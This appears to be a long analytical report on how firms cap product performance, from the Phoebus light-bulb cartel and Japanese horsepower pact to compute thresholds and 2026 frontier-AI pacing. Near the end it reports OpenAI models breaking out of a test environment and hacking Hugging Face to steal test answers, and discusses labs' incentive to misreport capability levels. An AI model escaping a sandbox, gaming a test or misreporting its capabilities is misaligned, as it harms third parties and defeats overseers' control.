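Japanese carmakers have a long tradition of *jishu-kisei*, or "mutual self-restraint", according to The Japan Times' *Why Japan finally got its foot off the brake* (2008). It began in the mid-1970s, when street gangs in fast cars and on motorcycles were worrying the police and the government. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers' Association suggested that speedometers stop at 180 km/h and that a device cut off the fuel at that speed.

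In about 1989 the carmakers added an engine power limit of 280 metric horsepower (276 in British and American units). The pact was informal, so the details come mostly from motoring journalists. The Autopian's *Electric Family Cars Are Becoming Too Powerful* quotes a 2004 *Car and Driver* article, which says the aim was to avoid a horsepower war in a country with a top speed limit of 62 mph. Car Throttle's *The Japanese Gentleman's Agreement Explained* notes that more than 10,000 people a year were dying on Japan's roads. EC, an engineering newsletter, says the carmakers also faced political pressure and the prospect of stricter regulation.

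The limit applied to advertised power, and some engines produced more. The News Wheel's *Moments in Car History* reports that Nissan's Skyline GT-R was advertised at 280 horsepower but made about 320. That figure comes from one motoring journalist, so it is weak evidence of how far other carmakers exceeded the limit.

The pact lasted about 15 years. By 2004, foreign carmakers were selling increasingly powerful cars. That July, Itaru Koeda of the trade association called for an end to the limit, saying the association had found no link between speed and road deaths. In October, Honda unveiled a 300-horsepower Legend. *Car and Driver* expected the other companies to follow quickly, based on the models they were developing.

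The motorcycle makers' cap began with an advertisement for the Suzuki Hayabusa, a motorcycle launched in 1999 that could exceed 300 km/h. Suzuki filmed a Hayabusa on a German autobahn overtaking two fast cars doing 250 km/h, the voluntary limit of most European carmakers. The film angered some European legislators, as Edwards reported in *Speed Bleed* (2000). In October, BMW officials travelled to Japan to propose a voluntary cap of 300 km/h, warning that further escalation might lead to legal speed limits or a ban on the fastest motorcycles. The National Motor Museum's *Suzuki GSX1300R Hayabusa* also mentions rumours of new laws and import bans.

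In December, Japanese and European manufacturers met in Bologna and agreed to "freeze and reduce" their top speeds and to stop using them in marketing. By 2001 no standard motorcycle was to exceed 299 km/h. The cap had little effect on BMW, since only one of its motorcycles made even 100 horsepower. Kawasaki was about to launch the 197 mph (317 km/h) ZX-12, so it cancelled the press launch and changed the engine's electronics, which made the motorcycle about 10 mph slower. Edwards, who found few people willing to speak on the record, predicted that tuners would soon be able to restore the missing speed.

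The manufacturers kept competing on power. The Los Angeles Times' *Suzuki Hayabusa is about speed, and then some* reports that Suzuki claimed 194 horsepower for the 2008 model, against 193 for Kawasaki's rival. Only an electronic limiter kept the Hayabusa from going faster than 186 mph (299 km/h). The limiter resembles a release cap, except that customers received the faster machine along with it. Software limits on an AI model may be just as easy to remove, particularly if customers can download the model.

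In 2007 the Italian manufacturer MV Agusta, which is not known to have joined the agreement, became the first to breach the limit openly when it advertised a motorcycle capable of 312 km/h. BMW, which had proposed the cap, also broke it once it had a fast motorcycle to sell, the S1000RR, which had almost 200 horsepower and reached 303 km/h. But this did not set off a general race, and later versions of the Hayabusa kept the limiter.

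### Cleaner exhausts

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It accused them of conspiring to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970). Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* pointed out that the government had encouraged the industry to work together on the problem. The suit alleged that the companies had used this cooperation to delay the technology since 1953, and named seven smaller manufacturers as co-conspirators.

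Part of the case concerned a 1955 agreement to share patents on pollution controls. A carmaker that invented a better device under such an agreement would gain little advantage, because its rivals could use it too. That weakens the incentive to invent, even if nobody promises to go slowly.

No court established that the companies had held the technology back. A grand jury investigated for 18 months and returned no indictment. After eight months of negotiation, the carmakers accepted a consent decree, a court order that settled the case without a trial. They refused to admit liability. An admission would have helped the states and cities that wanted to sue them for triple damages. In a related private case, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the plaintiffs did not try to prove any specific delay.

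If there was a cap, firms outside the group helped to end it. California law required new cars to have exhaust controls once the state had approved at least two suitable devices. In 1964 the state approved four devices from independent manufacturers. The carmakers then announced that they could fit their own systems to 1966 models, a year earlier than they had said before.

The consent decree also tried to restore competition in what the companies told regulators by barring the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from presenting a united front on standards, as the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982) explains. A regulator that hears the same answer from every company can't easily tell what is technically possible. The same court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) kept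 the ban on agreements to delay installing pollution controls, but only for five years.

The evidence is much stronger in a European case, because the companies acknowledged their part in it. Many diesel cars spray AdBlue, a solution of urea, into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. Using more AdBlue can remove more of them, but requires a larger tank or more frequent refills. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, coordinated their tank sizes and the distances between refills from June 2009 to October 2014. They also exchanged their assumptions about average AdBlue consumption, according to the European Commission's letter summarising its decision, *Case AT.40178* (2021).

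Each company could tell from this information roughly how much cleaning to expect from the others. DieselNet quotes the Commission as saying that the companies "removed the uncertainty" about whether anyone would go beyond the legal requirements. EUbusiness' *EU fines Daimler, VW EUR 875m for colluding on emissions cleaning* (2021) reports that all of them had the technology to do so. The case is separate from Volkswagen's use of software to cheat in emissions tests.

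The regulation in this case already existed. The companies had been holding regular technical meetings about how to meet emission limits that the EU introduced in 2007, according to the law firm Ashurst. The legal minimum gave them an obvious point at which to stop improving. A company that did much better might also have shown regulators that a stricter limit was feasible, although there is no proof that avoiding this was a motive.

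The coordination ended about three years before investigators inspected the companies' offices in October 2017. The inquiry began when Daimler applied for leniency, as JURIST's *European Commission imposes €875 million fine on BMW, Volkswagen* (2021) explains. Daimler paid nothing, while BMW and Volkswagen paid a total of €875 million. Because this was the first time the Commission had punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development, it reduced the fines by 20 percent. Kramer Levin's *Car emissions case* notes that the reduction applied to all the carmakers.

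The Commission chose not to pursue some of the companies' other cooperation. The companies had standardised the filler neck for AdBlue, developed a shared software platform, and set joint quality requirements for some parts, which each company remained free to exceed. They had also prepared common positions on future emissions laws, which the Commission accepted as long as the companies didn't use those positions to coordinate what they sold. A minimum standard that anyone may exceed is therefore quite different from an understanding that nobody will exceed it. AI labs that discuss common safety standards would have to make sure those standards don't become such an understanding.

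### The thousand-hour light bulb

The Phoebus cartel is the best-documented attempt to make a product worse. The world's leading light-bulb manufacturers, including Osram, Philips and companies linked to General Electric, founded it in Geneva in the mid-1920s. They divided up the world market and set a standard life of 1,000 hours for household bulbs, although some bulbs already lasted 2,500 hours or more. The shorter life was meant to increase sales, not to avoid regulation.

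Conversable Economist's *The Light Bulb Cartel and Planned Obsolescence* (2014) describes how the cartel enforced the limit. Factories regularly sent samples to a central laboratory in Switzerland and paid a fine if their bulbs lasted too long or not long enough. The cartel's engineers spent years changing filaments so that bulbs would fail at the right time. Between 1926 and the financial year 1933–34, the average life of a standard bulb fell by a third, from 1,800 hours to 1,205, which was still 20 percent above the target.

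Some manufacturers evaded the limit by selling bulbs rated for a slightly higher voltage than customers had at home. Running a bulb about 5 percent below its rated voltage roughly doubles its life, though it also makes the bulb dimmer. The cartel caught this by collecting statistics on the voltages of its members' bulbs, and Anton Philips, the head of Philips, complained to a General Electric executive that selling such bulbs was "a very dangerous practice".

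It is less clear how much customers lost. A longer-lasting bulb gives less light for the same electricity, so 1,000 hours could be a reasonable compromise. Britain's Monopolies Commission took that view in 1951, when it rejected the charge that manufacturers had deliberately made bulbs wear out. According to the minister's summary in Hansard (1951), the inquiry also found that British manufacturers agreed on prices and penalised any member that increased its market share. A US court had found in 1949 that General Electric chose how long its bulbs lasted mainly with profit in mind.

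The cartel was supposed to last until 1955. The Great Depression weakened it, as Conversable Economist recounts, and the Second World War ended it.

### Why these caps lasted

| Cap | Years | How the firms coordinated | Regulation they faced | What buyers gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese cars, 280 metric horsepower | About 1989–2004 | Informal pact, with a trade body involved | Possible new rules after a rise in road deaths | Power that was hard to use legally |
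| Motorcycles, 299 km/h | 2000 to about 2007 | Meeting of manufacturers | Possible speed limits or bans | Speed that was hard to use legally |
| US pollution controls (alleged) | 1953–1969 | Patent-sharing agreement and trade body | Emission standards | Cleaner exhaust, which mostly benefits other people |
| German diesel cars, cleaning beyond the legal minimum | 2009–2014 | Technical meetings | Existing emission limits | Cleaner exhaust, and possibly fewer refills |
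| Light bulbs, 1,000 hours | 1925–1939 | Contract with tests and fines | None | Longer life, partly offset by brighter light |

None of these caps was clearly tacit. The firms had a contract, held meetings or worked through a trade body, and in the American case the government accused them of conspiring. That fits the experiments in which groups of four could restrain themselves only after they had talked. Tacit caps may also be missing from these cases because they are harder to detect. A purely tacit cap would leave no minutes for investigators to find and no member who could confess to an agreement, and outsiders might think the technology had simply stopped improving. These cases show that firms can cap performance by agreement, but they provide little evidence of how often firms do so without one.

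The caps on Japanese cars' horsepower and motorcycles' top speed lasted for years without any known system of fines, probably because the missing performance mattered so little to customers. Few owners could use more than 276 horsepower on roads with a 62 mph limit, and even fewer had anywhere to ride at 300 km/h. The manufacturers could still compete on handling, comfort and price. Customers cared much more about how long a light bulb lasted, and the cap on bulb life needed laboratory testing and fines to enforce it.

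Extra capability is much of what AI labs sell. As models' time horizons lengthen, customers can give them work that older models could not do, whereas raising a motorcycle's top speed from 299 to 317 km/h does not shorten its owner's commute. Not every customer needs the strongest model, and many already choose cheaper ones. A lab that capped its models could probably keep those customers, but it would lose its most demanding customers to any rival that exceeded the cap.

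A supporter of the comparison might reply that AI developers also have more to fear from regulation, because a lab could lose permission to release any new model, while a motorcycle maker risked losing one type of product. But a company's possible loss is still limited to the value of the whole company.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a motorcycle maker expects future profits of 100 if it keeps to the cap. Selling the fastest motorcycle would raise this to 102 but create a 25 percent chance of a ban that costs the company 20. Its expected profit would then be 97, so it would keep to the cap even if its rivals never responded. Now suppose that a lab expects 100 under a cap and 150 if it releases a stronger model. Even if the release created a 25 percent chance of a law that wiped out all the lab's profits, the lab would expect 112.5. Fear of regulation alone would hold it back only if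 the chance of such a law were above one in three. When exceeding a cap is this profitable, the penalty must be very large or very likely to deter it.

The penalties so far have been smaller than that. The June directive kept Anthropic's strongest models off the market for less than three weeks, and a capability limit might not have prevented the directive, because a broken safeguard triggered it. Amodei has also asked Congress for binding rules on frontier models, which is hard to explain if his company's main aim is to avoid regulation.

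The motorcycle makers also knew what would satisfy their critics, because European legislators objected to one easily measured quality, top speed, which the companies could offer to limit. AI's critics worry about cyberattacks, biological weapons, job losses and loss of human control, and no single limit would address all of these concerns. The labs have already passed the published compute thresholds, so stopping at the next round number would not obviously prevent a stricter law. If Congress threatened to ban models above a particular level, the labs would have a clearer bargain, as credit card issuers did when they faced a threatened cap on interest rates in 1991.

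## Would each lab stop below a tripwire for its own reasons?

Several labs could independently stop below the same legal threshold, just as a motorcycle maker keeps to a speed cap whatever its rivals do if it would lose money by selling the fastest machine.

Economists call such a threshold a notch, because a firm that crosses it takes on a fixed cost all at once. Let V(x) be what a lab earns from a model of size x after paying to train it, T the threshold, and F the cost of the duties that begin there. If x* is the size the lab would choose without any duties, and x* is above T, the lab crosses only if

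V(x*) − F > V(T).

Suppose a lab would earn 100 from a model just below the tripwire and 104 from the model it would otherwise build, but crossing the tripwire brings duties that cost 6. Crossing would leave the lab with 98, so it stops below. Later, better chips and methods make the next generation worth 130. Crossing would now leave the lab with 124, so it goes ahead. Neither decision requires the lab to consider how its rivals would respond.

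In a growing industry, a notch may cause only a short pause. If the extra value of going further starts at 4 and doubles every six months, it passes 6 after three and a half months.

A poster by Alvero, a researcher at Columbia University, applies the model to banks. Banks already below the threshold aren't affected. Banks that would otherwise be slightly above it shrink to get below it, and those that would be far above it pay the regulatory cost. A bank on the boundary between these last two groups would lose as much profit by shrinking as by obeying the rules. Economists can therefore estimate what a rule costs by looking for an unusually large number of firms just below the threshold and unusually few just above it.

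### Firms and banks that stay small

Many French labour laws start to apply when a firm has 50 employees, including the duty to set up a works council. Garicano, Lelarge and van Reenen's *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* uses data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate that these laws cost the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labour. A fairly modest cost can therefore distort the size of firms.

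American banks face a similar line at $10 billion in assets under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that followed the financial crisis. The law limits the fees that banks above this line can charge on debit card payments. Banks that stayed above it for four consecutive quarters also had to run annual stress tests, which estimate how they would fare in a bad economy, and publish the results. A 2018 law raised the stress-test threshold to $250 billion. Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's blog, called the cost "nontrivial" and found banks bunching just under $10 billion. The bunching is concentrated in the years after Dodd-Frank passed.

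Economists infer substantial costs from this bunching, but much lower costs than banks report themselves. That is a reason for some caution about AI companies' estimates of what a law will cost them. The bunching also shifted after regulators replaced a $50 billion threshold with several others in 2019. There was less of it below $50 billion, and banks clustered below $100 billion and $250 billion instead.

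Thousands of French employers could hardly sustain a tacit agreement on staff numbers, and most don't compete with one another. A cluster of firms below a legal threshold is therefore not by itself evidence of collusion.

### Chips built to fit the export rules

The closest example in AI comes from hardware. In October 2022, the United States began requiring a licence to export chips to China if they met both of two conditions. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, these were a data transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second and a processing score (operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers) of at least 4,800. A manufacturer could therefore avoid the rule by lowering either figure below its threshold.

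Nvidia risked losing the $400 million in quarterly sales it had expected from China, according to Fortune (2023). In November 2022 it began selling the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the transfer rate cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, Data Center Dynamics reported. It later made the H800 by cutting the H100's transfer rate by about half. An Nvidia spokesperson said in AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban* that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could reprogram it to exceed the limit.

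Nvidia had reduced the specification that mattered least to its customers. SemiAnalysis says the new chips performed almost identically to the originals in actual AI work, and that Nvidia shipped hundreds of thousands of them to China. The law firm Simpson Thacher (2023) notes that other companies also designed chips to fall just outside the rule, and lists Intel's Gaudi2 among the chips made for China. Nvidia would have gained nothing by exceeding the limit alone, since it would then have needed a licence to sell the chip in China. Its reason to stay below the limit therefore did not depend on Intel cooperating or fearing retaliation.

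In October 2023, the Commerce Department dropped the transfer rate from the test and looked instead at total performance, performance per unit of chip area, and whether the manufacturer designed or marketed the chip for data centres. The department thought the modified chips could train AI models almost as well as the banned ones, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Nvidia responded by planning three more chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2, to fit the new limits, according to SemiAnalysis, cited by Data Center Dynamics.

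Nvidia gave up little by making weaker chips for China because it could sell its full-strength chips everywhere else. A lab could also offer a weaker model in Europe or in one American state. But keeping its largest training run under a threshold would limit the models it could offer to all its customers.

### Training runs near the thresholds

If labs were avoiding the compute thresholds, training runs should cluster just below 10^25 or 10^26 operations and be rare just above. Epoch AI's estimates show that models are not rare just above 10^25. Of the 33 models it lists at or above that threshold, nine fall between 1 and 2 × 10^25 and ten between 2 and 4 × 10^25. Six are no more than 20 percent above the threshold, including Mistral Large and Huawei's Pangu Ultra.

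This is a weak test, because the list seems to stop in mid-2025 and the European duties began only that August. Developers had known the threshold for some time, but they did not yet have any duties to avoid. The list also leaves out models below 10^25, so it can't show whether models cluster there. Epoch mentions 22 more models that are probably below the threshold but might be above it.

Epoch puts four models between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26, including OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, and only two above 10^26. This could look suspicious because President Biden's October 2023 executive order required companies to report on models above 10^26, and it was still in force in 2024, when OpenAI was presumably training GPT-4.5. But one of the two models above the line, Claude Opus 4, is there only because Epoch's best guess is 1.5 × 10^26, with a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

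Public estimates of training compute are so imprecise that it is almost impossible to find bunching in them. Epoch AI's database notes list possible errors of a factor of three for its most reliable compute figures, and factors of 10 and 30 for the two less certain classes. When Epoch infers compute from test scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A lab that stopped at 9 × 10^25 FLOP could appear in the data at 3 × 10^25 or 2.7 × 10^26. In France, by contrast, employers know whether they have 49 or 50 employees, a difference of only 2 percent. Researchers would need the labs' own compute counts to find bunching among them.

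Training runs also stopped growing for reasons that had little to do with the law. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) found that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. That would put them under about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and a tacit cap at 10^26 would have produced roughly the same pattern.

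According to Epoch, training runs stayed small because of competition and because reasoning techniques had made it much cheaper to improve a model after its initial training. These techniques let a developer get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the initial training compute. OpenAI could have applied them to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more time and experiments, and it was under pressure from competitors. Its spending on computing power for research rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so it does not seem to have been holding back. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* adds that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but it did not seem markedly better than smaller rivals.

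If labs were avoiding the 10^26 FLOP threshold, fewer models should exceed it than forecast. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolated earlier trends to about 30 notable models above it by the start of 2027, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028. But Epoch's scenarios for 2027 range from 10 to 80 models, so only a very large shortfall would stand out, and training methods that need less compute could also cause one.

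### What crossing costs

Under the notch model, we can also check more directly whether a lab would stop below the threshold by comparing the cost of the duties with the value of a stronger model. A lab that crosses the threshold and complies pays for staff, tests and reports, while one that doesn't comply risks a fine. Small likely fines would limit how much the threshold can deter a lab that cares only about money, because it could ignore the duties.

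The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million and required independent audits, according to the analysis for the California State Assembly. A company counts as a large developer only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so one maximum fine is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. For a lab with revenue of $50 billion, it is 0.002 percent.

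The European Union can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the lab with $50 billion in revenue, that is $1.5 billion, which would matter to any company. But the lab can avoid the fine by complying, so the threshold costs an honest lab only what it spends on compliance.

There are few good figures for that price. The best comparison is a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 for developers of advanced models. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, reports that the department expected compliance to take 5,000 hours a year across as many as 15 companies, or 333 hours each. Industry groups called this far too low, and the head of a payments company suggested up to $815,500 a year per company. California and the EU require considerably more than the rule's quarterly reports,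 but even at a hundred times the $815,500 figure, compliance would cost the $50 billion lab about $82 million a year, or 0.16 percent of its revenue.

Illinois has passed a law, SB 315, that has the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's and will require an annual independent audit from January 2028, according to a summary by METR (2026). By then, three states will have duties that begin at 10^26 operations. Each state's duties add to a developer's costs, although the developer can reuse much of the paperwork.

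Delay could cost more than paperwork. METR notes that the EU's code of practice, which most leading labs have signed, recommends giving evaluators at least 20 working days with a model before release. If a stronger model would add $5 billion a year to a lab's profit, a four-week delay would cost about $380 million. That is probably an upper limit, since labs test their models before release anyway. Even the full $380 million would be a small part of the first year's gain.

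The leading labs have also already done much of the compliance work. A company needs a safety framework once it has crossed 10^26 operations, and its next model adds mainly another round of tests and another report. A developer that has not yet crossed that line would avoid more work by staying below it. Staying under SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold is an even easier way to avoid most of the duties, because the threshold applies to revenue from the previous calendar year. A developer heading for $505 million could delay $10 million of sales until January and postpone those duties by a year.

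### A power to block release

The power to keep a model off the market is a much greater deterrent than the power to impose fines. The AI Act lets the European Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the EU's AI Office can now enforce the rules for general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. If a stronger model would raise the $50 billion lab's revenue by 30 percent, blocking it for a year would cost the lab $15 billion in sales. That is ten times the maximum European fine and 15,000 times California's maximum for one violation.

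In the notch model, a block also wastes the money the lab spent on training. Suppose the lab has to spend an extra 20 on the next generation before it learns whether it may sell it. If it gets permission, it earns 124 after training and duties, as before. If it doesn't, it still has its older model, worth 100, but it has spent 20 on training and 6 on duties, which leaves 74. With a probability b of a block, crossing pays only if

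124(1 − b) + 74b > 100,

so the lab stops at the line if it thinks the chance of a block is above 48 percent. Fixed duties alone would have to cost 30 to have the same effect, five times as much as in the example. The threshold for b would be lower if the government might also suspend the lab's older models, or if the block gave rivals time to catch up.

A power to block causes bunching only if labs know where it begins. They did not know this when the American government used its power against Anthropic in June, and other labs may have become more careful about safeguards instead.

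### Telling the two causes apart

A lab that crossed the line alone would gain in the short run under tacit collusion but lose under a notch. Suppose each lab earns C = 100 while all of them stay at the line and N = 80 once they are racing. If crossing alone earns a lab D = 124, then by the stability condition it holds back only if its discount factor is at least (124 − 100)/(124 − 80), or about 0.55. If crossing alone earns D = 98, the fraction is negative, so even a lab that cared nothing about the future would stop at the line.

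Outsiders can't observe what a lab would have earned by crossing the tripwire, so they have to infer it. If one lab crosses and the others rush to follow, that doesn't show whether they had been tacitly coordinating or each stopping for its own reasons, because both explanations can predict the rush. Suppose that once a rival has a stronger model, a lab earns 85 if it stays below the tripwire and 95 if it crosses, after paying for the added regulatory duties. It crosses because doing so is now more profitable, not to punish the rival. An independent cap can therefore collapse quickly if customers compare the labs' models closely.

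Comparing large and small labs is more informative. The duties cost both about the same, but a stronger model is worth more to a lab with more customers. A notch should therefore keep smaller developers below the threshold while the largest cross it, as happens with banks. If the largest lab also stayed below after paying for most of the duties with an earlier model, the notch would be a poor explanation for its choice.

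A repeal would be even better evidence of whether the labs were colluding. If a legislature repealed the duties at 10^26, labs that had stayed below that threshold to avoid the cost of compliance should soon train larger models, just as banks stopped bunching at $50 billion once that threshold was removed. Colluding labs could stay below the old threshold, because each would still expect the others to do so.

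At today's prices, the cost of the duties triggered by a regulatory threshold wouldn't keep a leading lab below it. If Congress set a public threshold above current models that triggered only reports and audits, and all four or five leading labs stopped just below it, an economist would have good reason to suspect tacit collusion, unless larger models were no longer worth their cost. If the law also let the government block models above the threshold, each lab might stop on its own. Investigators would then need internal documents showing whether the lab had worried about the regulator or its rivals.

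## What restraint have frontier labs shown so far?

No investigator has published documents of that kind, but since 2023 the labs have said publicly when they would hold back and when they wouldn't. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed some of their training. As far as outsiders can tell, neither did so to stay below a legal threshold.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. Under *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics still singled out the clause.

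Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had an escape clause from the start, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund for GovAI, a research institute. The first version, in 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second, in 2024, widened this to any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on other developers adopting similar ones.

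These clauses resemble a shop's promise to match any competitor's lower price, which can keep prices high even though it seems to favour customers. Suppose two shops each sell 100 televisions at $500 that cost them $400 each. A shop that cut its price to $480 and took all its rival's customers would raise its profit from $10,000 to $16,000. If the rival matched the cut at once, no customers would switch and the profit would fall to $8,000, so neither shop cuts its price when it knows the other will match.

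A promise to match weaker safeguards deters much less. A lab that drops its safeguards may win customers by releasing its model sooner, and its rival can win them back by doing the same. But both labs have then saved the cost of the safeguards, so the lab that went first still gains unless it expects to pay for the accidents. OpenAI's response would also be a poor threat because it would be slow and uncertain. The company "may" adjust its requirements, and it has to meet its own conditions first, which is probably good for safety.

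Anthropic reversed its approach in February 2026. It had previously promised strong safeguards for more dangerous models, and a pause if it couldn't provide them, unless its rivals failed to do likewise. It now promises more modest safeguards whatever its rivals do, and will go further only if they do too or if it has a clear lead. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", in a remark repeated in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

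If two labs both start with strong safeguards, or both with weak ones, and each changes only when the other does, they can stay at that level indefinitely. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards, but it now waits for other labs to move first on the most demanding measures.

Williams and Freund note that the lab has not lowered its existing safeguards. It also promised to try seriously to match any rival's more effective safeguard if the cost is comparable. A rival that wants the whole industry to be safer can therefore improve safety at both labs by adopting a better safeguard itself, although a rival that wants to stand out as the safest gains less.

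Anthropic has committed to slowing down alone if it has a clear lead. An appendix to its policy, quoted in the LessWrong post *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, requires the company to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until its rivals have caught up. In the post's imagined scenario, the lead is two months. The commitment is conditional, but it is not a tacit cap, because it depends on how far behind the rivals are and not on how they would respond.

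Anthropic also said it dropped its promise to pause because the promise gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold. Such a declaration could have forced the company to adopt very costly safeguards or stop. A lab's promise to stop at a threshold can therefore encourage a reported cap, in which the lab reports that a model is below the threshold when it is above it.

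### Offers and a letter

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way of pausing AI, according to Axios. The Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm, said it would slow down if others verifiably did the same. This offer was conditional, like Hassabis's and Amodei's answers at the World Economic Forum in January, and required no slowdown until others accepted it.

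On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were trying to steal the answers to the test. A week later, more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development.

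*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of safety and alignment at Google DeepMind among the signatories. The signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option of a slowdown, not a pause.

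Employees can't commit their employers, so the letter was not an agreement between labs, although Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. It may still have made restraint a little easier. In a stag hunt, each lab wants to hold back if it trusts the others to do the same, and each lab could see from the letter that senior people at its rivals were worried too.

### OpenAI pauses some training

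On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that its unreleased model Astra might have reached "Critical", the highest level for cyberattack capabilities in the company's framework. OpenAI said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this might be the first time a frontier lab has committed to slowing a model's development because of its hacking capabilities.

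OpenAI gave details eleven days later in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. OpenAI also introduced closer monitoring, which it estimated would add about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

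The large run restarted on August 28. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so. It judged the new safeguards sufficient and planned to release Astra soon, with tighter limits on access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI has since released Astra and an updated version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

This restraint was unilateral. OpenAI's models had just broken into another company, and OpenAI's framework required stronger safeguards for a Critical model, so it would presumably have paused even if it had expected rivals not to respond. Pachocki, its chief scientist, told reporters that it was important to start building tools for coordinating such pacing across labs and countries, which implies that the labs did not yet have them.

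The case is also the opposite of a reported cap, because OpenAI declared that its model had reached the top level even though that brought delay and expense. But the company treated the level as a point to add safeguards rather than a ceiling, and its largest run was under way again three weeks after the first warning.

Legal thresholds played no visible part. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under laws such as the EU AI Act, the Preparedness Framework "does not depend on specific legal compute thresholds". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was already revising the Preparedness Framework. The new version may well be stricter, but OpenAI will be setting the requirements for a Critical model when it already has one to sell.

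### Nine hours in September

On September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. He warned that within six to twelve months, a group of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet. Amodei hoped that slowing down would allow an extra year or two of safety research before models reached critical levels of capability. Letting in outside evaluators was the only part of his plan that Anthropic would carry out alone.

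Berkowitz (2026) records the replies to the essay in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. About an hour after it appeared, Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed an hour and a half later that "we need to pace the frontier". That evening, Hassabis wrote that the details needed work but the direction was correct.

The four labs endorsed a common position in nine hours, but none of the four men named a speed, a size of training run or a starting date. Rivals therefore had nothing precise to copy, and there was no way to tell whether anyone had broken the understanding. Perth's petrol companies took more than three years to coordinate, but BP had shown its rivals a day of the week and a price to follow.

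Amodei wrote that the democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. Epoch AI put that lead at seven months on average, less than the year or two he hoped to gain. To gain that much time, he would need China to slow down as well or fall further behind.

The exchange was also less spontaneous than it looked. Three days after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, so the conversations had begun before the essay was published (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). Lehane described them as about safety, which need not include the speed of progress. But if the three labs did slow down together after that, it would be hard to call their restraint tacit. *The AI slowdown pact is now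 a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers have already sued, alleging an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

Any agreement seems to have lacked terms. In October, Altman took OpenAI's employees through three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*. The Information expected OpenAI to find out how hard it is to pace AI at all, let alone to get every frontier developer to agree on how.

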